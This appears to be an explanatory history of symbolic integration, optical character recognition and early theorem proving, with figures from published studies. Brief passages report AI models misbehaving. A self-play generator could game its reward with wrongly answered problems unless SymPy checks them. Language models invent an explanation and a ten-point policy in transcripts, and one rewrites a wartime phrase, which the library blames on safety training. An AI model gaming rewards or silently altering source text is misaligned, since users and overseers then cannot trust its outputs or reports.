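Moses had already used this theory in SIN. A third-stage method guessed the form of the answer and then solved for its coefficients. Another part of the program could prove that a few integrals, including that of $e^{x^2}$, have no elementary answer.

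Robert Risch turned the theory into a general decision procedure. He dealt with exponentials and logarithms in *The problem of integration in finite terms* (1969) and outlined the rest in a four-page paper, *The solution of the problem of integration in finite terms* (1970).

Geddes explains the steps in *Algorithms for Indefinite and Definite Integration in Maple*. The algorithm first lists the exponentials and logarithms needed to write the integrand. If both $e^{x^2}$ and $e^{2x^2}$ appear, it counts only one, because the second is the square of the first. It then replaces the last function on the list with a symbol $\theta$ and treats the integrand as a ratio of polynomials in $\theta$. Ordinary polynomial algebra breaks the problem into smaller ones about the coefficients, which contain one fewer function. The algorithm repeats this until only ratios of polynomials in $x$ remain, and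 these always have elementary antiderivatives. If a step requires a condition that can't hold, this proves that the original integral has no elementary answer.

The integrals of $1/(x\ln x)$ and $1/\ln x$ show how such a condition works. With $\theta = \ln x$, an elementary answer to either one would have to be $c\ln\theta$ for some constant $c$, and its derivative is $c/(x\theta)$. For $1/(x\ln x)$ this gives $c = 1$, so the answer is $\ln(\ln x)$. For $1/\ln x$ it would require $c = x$, which isn't a constant, so there is no elementary answer.

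The integral of $e^{x^2}$ takes a little more work. Set $\theta = e^{x^2}$. Differentiating $q(x)\theta^k$ gives $(q' + 2kxq)\theta^k$, so each power of $\theta$ stays separate from the others, and a new logarithm can't produce $\theta$ alone. The answer must therefore be $q(x)e^{x^2}$, where $q$ is a *rational function* (a ratio of polynomials). Differentiating it and dividing by $e^{x^2}$ gives

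$$q' + 2xq = 1.$$

Suppose the denominator of $q$ is zero at some point $a$, so that $q$ grows like $1/(x-a)^k$ near $a$. Then $q'$ grows faster, like $1/(x-a)^{k+1}$, and $2xq$ can't cancel it, so $q' + 2xq$ can't equal 1. So $q$ must be a polynomial. It can't be zero, so let its degree be $n$. Then $2xq$ has degree $n+1$ and $q'$ has a lower degree, so $q' + 2xq$ has degree at least 1 and again can't equal 1. Therefore no such $q$ exists, and $e^{x^2}$ has no elementary antiderivative.

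SIN solved a similar integral, $\int(1+2x^2)e^{x^2}dx$, which leads to the equation $q' + 2xq = 1 + 2x^2$. This equation has the solution $q = x$, so the integral is $xe^{x^2}$. A heuristic program that failed on both integrals could not distinguish between them.

The final method came from a nineteenth-century theorem and polynomial algebra, so it drew little from SAINT's search, although practical systems still try quick heuristics first.

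### Where the algorithm falls short

Risch's procedure must determine whether an expression equals zero, which is not always possible. According to Moses, Daniel Richardson announced in 1966 that no algorithm can do this for every formula built from a variable, the rational numbers, $\pi$, $\ln 2$, exponentials, sines, cosines and $\ln|x|$.

Richardson started from a 1961 proof by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson that no algorithm can decide, for every equation made from whole-number polynomials and powers of two, whether it has a whole-number solution. Since $\sin \pi x$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, formulas with sines can express such equations. For each equation, Richardson constructed a function $M(x)$ that is zero everywhere if the equation has no solution and equals 1 over some interval if it has one.

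He then considered the integral of $M(x)e^{x^2}$. If $M$ is always zero, the integral is zero. Otherwise the integrand equals $e^{x^2}$ over some interval, and the integral is not elementary. An algorithm that could decide every such integral could therefore decide all the equations too, which is impossible.

Richardson's result doesn't contradict Risch's, because Richardson's construction needs the absolute value $|x|$, which Risch's elementary functions exclude. But even without $|x|$, the procedure may need to determine whether some combination of constants is zero, and such questions can be hard. Nobody knows, for instance, whether $e + \pi$ is rational. So the procedure is complete only if there is a separate way to decide whether these combinations are zero.

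Checking an integral by differentiation runs into the same problem, since a program has to recognise that the derivative and the integrand are equal even when they look different. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), a study of language models, uses a grader that first compares the structure of the two expressions, then compares their values at random points, and finally searches for a symbolic proof within a time limit.

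Another limit is the software. *Risch's Theorem*, a chapter on integrating functions with roots, called integration probably the area of computer algebra where systems fell furthest short of users' expectations. A full description of the procedure takes over a hundred pages, and the hardest part is handling functions that combine roots with exponentials and logarithms.

In *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, Desmond (2026) measured how much current systems still miss. He generated every formula up to a certain size from a fixed set of operations and differentiated each one to get a large collection of integrals with known answers. On one set of 49,538, the free system SymPy solved 95.1% and Mathematica 95.9%. After he gave them more time and other strategies, there were still 232 that neither could solve. FriCAS, which has the most complete open-source version of Risch's procedure, solved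 218 of those.

Across all the sets he tested, three integrals defeated all six systems. The simplest is

$$\int \frac{(2x+1)e^x+1}{2\sqrt{x+e^{-x}}}\,dx = e^x\sqrt{x+e^{-x}}.$$

This integral combines a root with an exponential, as do the other two. Desmond notes that a person can find these answers with a little trial and error, and that language models can too. The theory covers integrals like this one, so failures on such small formulas must come from gaps in the programs.

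Definite integrals, which ask for the area under a curve between two limits, raise separate problems. The textbook method subtracts the antiderivative's value at one limit from its value at the other, but this works only if the antiderivative has no jumps in between. Geddes gives the example

$$\int_1^2 \frac{x^4-3x^2+6}{x^6-5x^4+5x^2+4}\,dx.$$

The integrand is always positive, so the area must be too. The basic algorithm returns an antiderivative containing complex logarithms. Its derivative is correct, but it has a jump at $\sqrt2$. Subtracting its values at the limits therefore gives about −3.46, whereas the true area is 2.82. A program can correct this by splitting the integral at $\sqrt2$ or by finding an antiderivative without a jump.

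The area under a curve can have a simple value even when the function has no elementary antiderivative. For example, the area under the whole bell curve $e^{-x^2}$ is exactly $\sqrt\pi$. Scientists often need such integrals. They also use functions that aren't elementary, such as the error function, which is defined by the integral of $e^{-x^2}$. Mathematicians have extended Risch's procedure to some of these functions but not to many others in common use.

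### Neural networks that integrate

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) instead treated integration as translation, training a neural network to convert one formula, represented as a sequence of symbols, into another. They made half of their training examples by differentiating random formulas, which is easier than integrating them, and used each derivative as the problem and the original formula as the answer.

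On 500 test problems made in the same way, the network's first answer was correct for 98.4%. When it could propose ten answers and a program checked them all, it solved 99.6%. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%.

These results overstate the network's advantage because it had trained on the same kind of problem. A version trained only on these examples solved 27.5% of a second set, made up of random functions that SymPy could integrate, even with fifty attempts at each. It failed on some as simple as $x^5\sin x$. In its training examples the answer was usually shorter than the problem, but in the second set it was usually longer. Training on several kinds of examples raised the score to 94.3%.

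Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) report in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* that a later analysis found up to 74% of the test expressions in some of the data differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. The network also can't prove that an integral has no elementary answer, however many of its guesses fail, so it lacks the completeness of Risch's procedure.

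Much of the later work therefore uses learning to guide conventional software. Maple has 13 integration methods and tries them in turn until one succeeds. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) uses a neural network to choose the method likely to give the best form of the answer, because correct answers can vary greatly in length. Shafiq and colleagues also describe a network that helps SymPy choose each step of a solution, and using it reduced the number of steps by a factor of six. Moses had written the clues for such choices in SIN by hand. A bad choice may waste time, but it doesn't produce a wrong answer, because the software applies only valid rules.

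Language models that write out their own solutions don't have this protection, but a program can still check their answers. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such checks to train a small, four-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model generated integrals and their answers, and another tried to solve them. The first copy received a higher reward when the second failed, but only if SymPy confirmed the first copy's answer by differentiating it. Without this check, the first copy could have been rewarded for problems with wrong answers.

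Over three rounds, the solver's single-attempt success rate rose from 28.8% to 51.0% on a set of competition integrals and from 52.5% to 74.6% on an easier set. R-Zero, an existing self-play method without the SymPy check, reached 30.5% and 62.0% after as many rounds.

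## How did machines learn to read print and handwriting?

No rule can settle whether a hurried pen stroke is a 1 or a 7 in the way that a program can check an integral by differentiating it. A machine's reading can only be judged against that of careful people, who sometimes disagree. Hubert Dreyfus expected machines to learn to read typed pages, but he expected little progress on complex patterns in noise, which describes much handwriting. Machines now read clean print and a good deal of handwriting at expert level, but they still fail on difficult pages.

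### Matching letters against templates

In 1951 David Shepard, an American government cryptanalyst, built Gismo, an optical character recognition (OCR) machine, in his spare time, according to History of Information's *David Shepard Invents the First OCR System "GISMO"*. The company he founded installed a reader at *Reader's Digest* in 1955. A 1961 survey, the National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition*, credits Shepard's company with the first use of optical reading in production.

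A common method at the time was *template matching*, which compares the image of a character with a stored pattern. Hartley (2026), in *Tales from the Vault Postal OCR System*, describes an experimental machine he worked on at the electronics company Philco in 1960. A moving spot of light scanned a line of print, and the machine turned the reflected light into black and white cells. The image then slid past a panel of sockets laid out like a small piece of the page. For each cell that mattered, an engineer plugged in a resistor, which gave the cell a weight. The machine recognised the letter if

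$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a black cell and 0 for a white one, $w_i$ is the weight, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Hartley's first template was for P, as in Philco. Visitors from the Post Office then asked for R, which is a P with an extra leg, and he built a template that found the R without mistaking the P for it.

A five-by-five grid is enough to show the method's weakness. The first two patterns below are templates for T and 7, and the other two are characters that a machine might have to read.

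```
T template    7 template    T moved right    slanted 7
. # # # .     . # # # .     . . # # #        . # # # .
. . # . .     . . . # .     . . . # .        . . . # .
. . # . .     . . . # .     . . . # .        . . # . .
. . # . .     . . . # .     . . . # .        . . # . .
. . # . .     . . . # .     . . . # .        . . # . .
```

Suppose the machine counts the cells in which an image agrees with each template and picks the higher count.

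| Image | Cells agreeing with T | Cells agreeing with 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T in the right place | 25 | 17 | T |
| T moved one cell right | 15 | 23 | 7 (wrong) |
| Slanted 7 | 23 | 19 | T (wrong) |

Sliding the image past the templates, as the Philco machine did, corrects the first mistake because the T eventually lines up exactly with its template. It doesn't help with the slanted 7, which has a different shape. An engineer could add a template for that shape, but every new typeface, size and handwriting style would need more templates.

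One way around the problem was to control what people printed. The American Bankers Association recommended magnetic ink for checks in 1956, and designers drew typefaces whose characters machines could easily tell apart. How OCR Works' *Where Does This Technology Come from?* lists E13B, OCR-A and OCR-B among them. Early handwriting readers also required people to write carefully. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *【Hitachi】 H-8257 / H-8957 Optical Character Readers* explains that Hitachi's machines were accurate enough for practical use if people followed simple rules of penmanship.

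Another way was to measure a few *features* of a character instead of comparing every cell. A machine could record which of several fixed lines the ink crossed, for example, or follow the curve of a stroke. In the grid above, a good feature is the point where the downstroke leaves the bar. This is the middle in both Ts and the right-hand end in both 7s, so this one measurement identifies all four correctly. But somebody has to think of such features, and LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, observed that the accuracy of these systems depended largely on how well the designer chose them, and that this work had to start again for each new problem.

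### Reading printed addresses

After Hartley's demonstration, the Post Office gave Philco a contract for address readers, and the company delivered 30 machines that read the city and state on machine-printed envelopes. Hartley recalls that they sorted over four billion pieces in one year, more accurately than people at keyboards did. However, the timeline of postal automation in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter* (Govindaraju, 2016) describes machines as barely able to read print in 1965. Neither account gives test results, but both could be true, since Philco's machines had to recognise only a limited set of place names in clean type.

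The first computer-driven single-line reader went into service in Los Angeles in 1982. It read only the last line of the address, which contains the city, state and ZIP code, and printed a matching bar code on the envelope so that simpler machines could do the rest of the sorting. A five-digit ZIP code identifies only a post office or part of its area. The Postal Service had introduced a nine-digit code that could identify a single block or building, but only 59 mailers had converted to it by late May 1984.

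A *multi-line reader* read up to four lines of the address and looked them up in a computerised directory, so it could often find the nine-digit code even if the sender had left it out. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Review of Postal Automation Strategy* (1984) estimated that these machines would find the longer code for about 65% of the mail with five-digit codes, and possibly 75%, and concluded that they were a better investment than the hundreds of single-line readers the Postal Service was buying. Such a directory also helps catch mistakes, because a misread street name will seldom match a real street in the same ZIP code.

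### Networks that learn their own features

Reading handwritten addresses required a better way to recognise characters. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a neural network on digits from ZIP codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. The network learned all its weights, whereas people had chosen those in the first few layers of the group's previous system by hand.

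It was a *convolutional network*, which applies template matching to small parts of a character instead of the whole. Each template, or *filter*, covers five by five pixels and responds to a local feature such as an edge, a corner or the end of a stroke. The network slides the filter across the image and records how well it fits at each position. If $x$ is the image, $w$ the filter and $b$ a constant, the value at row $r$ and column $c$ is

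$$h_{r,c} = s\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_{ij}\,x_{r+i-1,\,c+j-1}\Big),$$

where $s$ is a function that keeps the result within fixed limits. These values form a *feature map*. Since the same 25 weights and one constant serve every position, a filter that can find a corner in one place can find it anywhere. If the character moves one pixel to the right, so does the pattern in the feature map.

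The next layer, for *subsampling*, averages each two-by-two block of the map, which halves the number of rows and columns and blurs the exact position of each feature. LeCun and colleagues use the digit 7 to explain why this helps. If an image has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down, it is a 7, and the precise positions don't matter. The slanted 7 that template matching failed on has all three features. A second round of filters and subsampling detects combinations of features, and the final layer gives each of the ten digits a score.

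The network starts with random weights and learns by *gradient descent*. For each training image, it measures an error $E$, which is larger the further its scores are from the right answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Backpropagation* calculates all the derivatives efficiently by working backward from the output. Because a filter applies the same weights at many positions, the program adds up the derivatives from all those positions. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had already alternated filters and subsampling in a network called the Neocognitron, but he did not train it with backpropagation.

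Sharing weights also reduces the training data a network needs. The 1989 network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. It misread 3.4% of a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. It read every printed digit correctly, although the fonts were new to it, so its error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6%. About half the errors came from ZIP codes that had been badly split into digits before reaching the network, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the test data.

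LeNet-5, the 1998 version, had about 60,000 independent weights. LeCun and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection they had assembled from digits written by high-school students and Census Bureau employees. MNIST had 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. They compared LeNet-5 with many other methods on the same images.

| Method | Error rate on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
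| Nearest stored example | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network with one layer of 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| LeNet-1, similar in size to the 1989 network | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained with distorted copies as well | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

The first two results show how accurate whole-character templates can be. A linear classifier in effect uses one weighted template for each digit, like the one Hartley wired by hand, but a program learns the weights. The nearest-example method uses all 60,000 training images as templates and still makes about five times as many mistakes as LeNet-5.

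A support vector machine, a different kind of learning program, reached a low error rate of 1.1% without convolution, though it needed much more computation. It had no built-in knowledge of images, so it would have done equally well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. More data also helped. The team added copies of the original digits that they had shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted at random. Some of the 82 digits that LeNet-5 still misread were ambiguous, but a person could easily have read several of the others.

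### From digits to whole checks

MNIST digits are already separated and centred, but on a bank check a machine has to find the amount and work out where each character begins and ends. The amount in figures is easy to find on a personal check but hard to read, because people write it by hand. On a business check it is usually printed, but it can be almost anywhere, among dates, check numbers and other numbers.

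The check reader built around LeNet-5 kept several possible readings of the amount until the final step. It picked out several rectangles that might contain the amount and gave each a penalty according to how unlikely its size and position were. It then cut the writing in each rectangle into pieces of ink, deliberately making more cuts than necessary, and considered different ways of joining neighbouring pieces into characters. LeNet-5 gave each possible character a penalty for every symbol it might be. It was also trained to recognise fragments that were not characters. The program then discarded any sequence that could not be an amount of money and chose the remaining sequence with the lowest total penalty.

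Suppose someone writes 47 with a gap between the two strokes of the 4, so the program finds three pieces of ink. The penalties in this example are invented.

| Grouping of the pieces | Reading | Penalties | Total | Possible amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate characters | L17 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| First two pieces joined | 47 | 0.3 + 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Three separate characters | 617 | 1.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 | 2.2 | Yes |

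Judging by shape alone, the program would choose L17. The rule about amounts eliminates that reading, so the program chooses 47. A program that had fixed the cuts before trying to recognise anything might never have considered 47.

The penalties also provide a measure of confidence. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, turn each total into a relative probability and divide the best one by the sum over all permitted readings. If the last two rows are the only ones, this gives

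$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5} + e^{-2.2}} \approx 0.85.$$

If the confidence is too low, the program rejects the check and leaves it to a person.

LeCun and colleagues' check-reading program read 50% of a realistic mixture of business and personal checks correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong. Banks considered automatic reading worth paying for at that level, and this was one of the first systems to reach it. On 646 printed business checks, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong, while the previous system had read 68% at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bigger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for amounts, and a design that was easy to adjust. Banks began using the system in June 1996, and it has since read millions of checks.

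### Why it pays to reject

The ZIP code network of 1989 misread about 4.6% of handwritten digits when it classified every one. When it could reject the 9% with the least certain classifications, the error rate fell to 1%, leaving about 90% of all the digits read correctly.

To sort a letter correctly, the network must read all five digits of the ZIP code correctly. If errors are independent, a network that always answers gets $0.954^5$, or 79%, of ZIP codes right and 21% wrong. If a person handles every letter with a rejected digit, the network accepts $0.91^5$, or 62%, of letters. Of all letters, $0.90^5$, or 59%, are accepted and go to the right place, and 3% go to the wrong one. Suppose that having a person type in a ZIP code costs one unit, recovering a letter sent to the wrong place costs ten, and people make no mistakes. The costs per hundred letters are as follows.

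| Method | Right by machine | Passed to people | Wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People type every code | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Machine always answers | 79 | 0 | 21 | 210 |
| Machine rejects doubtful digits | 59 | 38 | 3 | 68 |

The machine that always answers reads more letters correctly but costs twice as much as having no machine. The one that rejects some letters saves about a third. Rejecting an item saves money when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of having a person read the item. With these costs, that happens when the chance of error is above 10%. If the same costs applied to check amounts, the amount read as 47 with a confidence of 0.85 would go to a person.

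Real savings would differ somewhat. One person usually writes the whole ZIP code, so errors in its digits are not independent. Le Cun and colleagues also chose the network's rejection thresholds using the test digits, which makes the results look better. But the postal service had good reason to fear mistakes more than rejections. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju note in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* that a wrong code makes a letter more expensive to deliver and damages the public's opinion of the service.

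### Handwritten mail

A postal machine's *read rate* is the share of items it accepts and processes instead of passing them to a person. The read rate for handwritten mail in the United States rose from only 2% in 1997 to about 53% by 1999, according to Mayer in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. The Postal Service was then aiming for 80% by 2001. By 2014, Govindaraju reports, machines were sorting 98% of handwritten letters without manual work. The number of letters whose addresses people had to type in fell from 19 billion in 1997 to 2 billion in 2014, although people were also sending fewer letters by then.

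Govindaraju, who led some of this work at the University at Buffalo, describes its central idea as using a *lexicon*, or list of possible words. Once a program has read the ZIP code and house number, it can get a short list of streets from the postal directory and needs only to pick the name that best fits the writing. LeCun and colleagues tested the effect of such lists on words written with an electronic pen. Their program misread 17% of the words with no list, 3.2% with a list of about 25,000 words, and 1.6% with a list of 350.

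A read rate means little without an error rate, because a machine could reach 100% by accepting everything. To measure both, Lawson and colleagues proposed a test on a million handwritten envelopes. People with access to the postal databases would work out the right code for 100,000 of them. Some addresses are incomplete or wrong, and some digits are ambiguous, so the testers needed detailed rules to decide what counted as the right answer. A machine can therefore match or beat people at reading handwriting, but handwriting can't be mastered completely the way checkers was when it was solved.

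### Old handwriting and general-purpose models

Historical documents are harder to read than envelopes because a letter from 1780 can contain almost any words, and there is no directory to check them against. The historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy tested a new approach. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries (2025) recalls a scholar who hoped in 1968 that computers would soon scan whole books, and argues that computers can now do the equivalent for English handwriting.

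The program was Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google that accepts images as well as text. It needed no special training on the documents. The test set contained 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including letters, legal papers, minutes and journals, and ran to about 10,000 words. Humphries and Leddy ran each document through the model ten times. They measured the *character error rate*, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or substitute to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the true text.

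| Reader | Material | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, counting every difference | Old handwriting | 1.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, leaving out minor and ambiguous differences | Old handwriting | 0.69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, counting every difference | Old handwriting | 4.28% |
| Transkribus, a specialised program, without extra training | English documents | About 8% |
| Experienced professional typists | Typewritten text | 0.95% on average |
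| Novice typists | Typewritten text | 3.2% on average |

The second row leaves out differences that were mostly in punctuation and capital letters, along with illegible words and formatting. On the strict count, Gemini 3 falls between novice and experienced typists, and its material was harder. That supports calling it expert-level on documents like these, but it doesn't support a precise ranking, because the typists' figures come from a 1980s study and nobody asked typists to transcribe the same 50 documents.

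The model also makes different errors from typists, who mostly hit the wrong key. In about 61% of its errors, Gemini replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling. The National Bureau of Standards had suggested in 1961 that a reading machine could use spelling to correct letters misread from a bad image, for example by changing "acoui" to "acqui". A language model does this very well, but it sometimes also corrects the original writer's own mistakes, which a historian may want to keep.

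Other researchers think it is too early to call the problem solved. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (2025) criticises a similar claim by another historian, Dan Cohen, who had tested Gemini 3 on three letters. It points out that all three were in English, that the model stopped partway through the third, and that it made mistakes in the two that Cohen called perfect. In one, it marked a word as crossed out when it wasn't, and added a plausible but false explanation. The letters might also have been in the model's training data. Humphries's larger test answers part of this criticism, and he tried to choose documents the model was unlikely to have seen, but he couldn't check whether it had. His documents were also all in English. One of his readers reported that the model sometimes skips whole lines.

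Humphries later found a way to catch many of the remaining errors. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), he compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts with those of two other models and marked each place where either one differed. The 374 marked places, in about 10,000 words, included 106 of the 139 errors that were not just punctuation or capitals. A person could therefore correct 76% of these errors by checking only 4% of the text. This applies the bank's reject option to single words. The method can't catch errors that all three models make, such as changing the writer's "Mooss" to "Moose".

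### Difficult pages

These models can misread even clear print if the layout is unusual. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* (2026) describes a test on five legible clippings from 1940s Chinese newspapers, whose columns run from right to left and wrap around pictures and headlines. Doubao, a Chinese model, read some columns in the wrong order and got stuck repeating characters. GPT-5 lost its place in an article about re-educating prisoners and made up a ten-point policy that fitted the headline. Gemini 3 followed the columns better, but it turned a phrase about plays on the atrocities of "Japanese bandits" into one about meaningful everyday plays. The library blames the model's safety training, though the model may have confused two similar characters. Five clippings chosen for their difficulty can't give an overall error rate, but they show that a transcript can be fluent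 and still have little to do with the printed text.

Later in the year, *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced a much larger test, PureDocBench, with 1,475 pages such as invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page comes in a clean version, a version with simulated damage such as ageing or poor photocopying, and a "real" version that someone has photographed, photocopied or shared as a compressed screenshot. The researchers tested 58 programs and scored them out of 100 on a combination of text, formulas and tables.

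| Version of the page | Best program | Best score | Average loss compared with clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | TeleOCR | 87.16 | |
| Simulated damage | GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.03 | 3.34 |
| Real | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.73 | 11.61 |

The highest average score over all three versions was 79.69, and the mean for all the programs was 63.84. Specialised programs that analyse the layout first and then read each region lost 14.23 points on the real pages, while general-purpose models lost 9.30. TeleOCR, the specialised program that led on clean pages, lost 18 points.

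These scores measure something harder than recognising characters. A program can read every word correctly and still lose points for misplacing a table cell or writing a formula wrongly, so a score of 80 doesn't mean one character in five is wrong. But some errors would matter a great deal in practice. On one clean page with a table of company ratings, a program left out the label "Social" and its weight of 25% but kept the labels on either side and all three scores.

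## How far did automated theorem proving get, and when?

When a proof spells out every step, a fixed rule can settle whether it is correct by checking that each step follows from earlier ones. The difficulty lies in finding the proof. Programs had completely mastered the simplest branch of logic by 1960, but none settled a well-known open problem until 1996, and AI did not reach expert level in research mathematics until the 2020s.

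The earliest theorem-proving program attracted little notice. Martin Davis wrote it in 1954 and never published the results, according to O'Leary (1991) in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*. The program used a known procedure for deciding whether statements about adding whole numbers are true. The procedure was so slow that the program's greatest achievement was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

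### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program that solved problems as people do. They considered chess and geometry before choosing logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). Simon worked through the method by hand on 15 December 1955. Their program, the Logic Theorist, running on a computer, produced its first proof on 9 August 1956.

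The theorems are about statements built with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). *Principia* starts from a few axioms and defines $p \to q$ as $\neg p \lor q$. The first theorem the program proved, number 2.01, is $(p \to \neg p) \to \neg p$, which means that a statement is false if it implies its own negation. Substituting $\neg p$ for $a$ in the axiom $(a \lor a) \to a$ gives $(\neg p \lor \neg p) \to \neg p$, which is the theorem by the definition of →.

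When substitution wasn't enough, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove a statement $B$, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form $A \to B$, then tried to prove $A$ instead. Theorem 2.06 shows how this works:

$$(p \to q) \to ((q \to r) \to (p \to r)).$$

An earlier theorem, 2.04, allows two conditions to change places: $(a \to (b \to c)) \to (b \to (a \to c))$. Its right-hand side matches the goal if $a$ is $q \to r$, $b$ is $p \to q$ and $c$ is $p \to r$. The left-hand side then becomes the new goal:

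$$(q \to r) \to ((p \to q) \to (p \to r)).$$

This is theorem 2.05, so the proof is finished. Working backwards kept the search close to the goal, whereas combining axioms at random would mostly have produced irrelevant theorems.

History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* notes that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and that its new proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the one in the book. The program ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14, but its designers knew of one that its methods could never prove.

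### Wang's systematic programs

Hao Wang spent the summer of 1958 at IBM writing programs to prove theorems from the same book. He used a discovery by the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen that one can arrange a proof so that no step is more complex than the conclusion. A program can therefore start with the conclusion and break it into simpler statements.

Wang wrote each problem as a *sequent*, with one list of statements on the left of an arrow and another on the right. A sequent means that if everything on the left is true, at least one statement on the right is true. The program removed the first connective by a fixed rule and repeated this until only letters remained. It needed three steps for theorem 2.45, which states that $p$ is false if "$p$ or $q$" is false.

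| Sequent | What the program did |
|---|---|
| ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p | Started with the theorem |
| ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q | Removed a "not" by moving its statement to the other side |
| p ⇒ p ∨ q | Did the same with the other "not" |
| p ⇒ p, q | Replaced "or" on the right with a comma |

The letter $p$ is now on both sides, so the theorem holds. Some rules produce two sequents, both of which must hold. For example, the false claim "if $p$ or $q$, then $p$" splits into $p ⇒ p$ and $q ⇒ p$. The second has no letter on both sides, so the claim fails when $q$ is true and $p$ is false. Since every step removes a connective, the program always stops with a proof or a counterexample.

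*Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports that Wang's program proved all of the more than 200 theorems listed in the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica* in about 37 minutes. Proving them took less than three minutes, and the rest of the time went to reading input and printing. The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and had failed to prove 2.31 after 23 minutes. Wang's program proved them in about three and six seconds respectively. The two programs ran on different computers, so the times aren't strictly comparable. But the Logic Theorist's method was also incomplete, meaning there were theorems it could not prove however fast the computer.

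Newell, Shaw and Simon had dismissed systematic methods, estimating that one such method would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient one. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had "failed even to kill the chicken". This was a little unfair, because they were trying to imitate human thinking and had deliberately avoided brute force. But Wang's method was clearly better for proving theorems in propositional logic.

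The next five chapters of *Principia* use *predicate logic*, which adds "for every" and "there is". Another of Wang's programs proved about 85% of their roughly 150 theorems in an hour. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* later reported that IBM's Stretch computer had proved 376 of the book's theorems in nine minutes, after Wang spent seven hours coding them.

No one had reason to expect this to go so well, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that predicate logic has no decision procedure. Wang found to his surprise that every theorem of predicate logic in *Principia* belonged to a simple part of the logic that does have one, so the book was an easy test of a theorem prover, although it had looked like a severe one.

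### Resolution and the explosion of clauses

For predicate logic as a whole, the most a program can guarantee is that it will find a proof whenever one exists. In 1965 the logician J. Alan Robinson published a method that does this with a single rule, called *resolution*. The program assumes that the statement to be proved is false and searches for a contradiction.

Resolution requires every statement to be written as *clauses*, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. If one clause contains $A$ and another contains $\neg A$, the rule cancels the two and joins what is left. From $A \lor B$ and $\neg A \lor C$ it derives $B \lor C$. This is valid because $A$ can't be both true and false, so at least one of $B$ and $C$ must be true.

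Suppose we know that every multiple of four is even and that 12 is a multiple of four, and we want to prove that 12 is even. The program starts with three clauses:

1. ¬Four(x) ∨ Even(x)
2. Four(12)
3. ¬Even(12), the denial of what we want to prove

If x is 12, Even(x) in the first clause cancels with the third clause, leaving ¬Four(12). That cancels with the second clause, leaving an empty clause. An empty clause has no alternative that could be true, so the program has found a contradiction, and 12 must be even.

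*Unification* means finding the value of x that makes two clauses match. Earlier programs for predicate logic had tried one value after another. Robinson's method substitutes only what a match requires, so a single step can cover infinitely many particular cases.

Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, resolution will eventually derive the empty clause, but nobody can put a general limit on how long that takes. If the statement isn't a theorem, the search may go on forever, and the user can't tell whether it will ever end.

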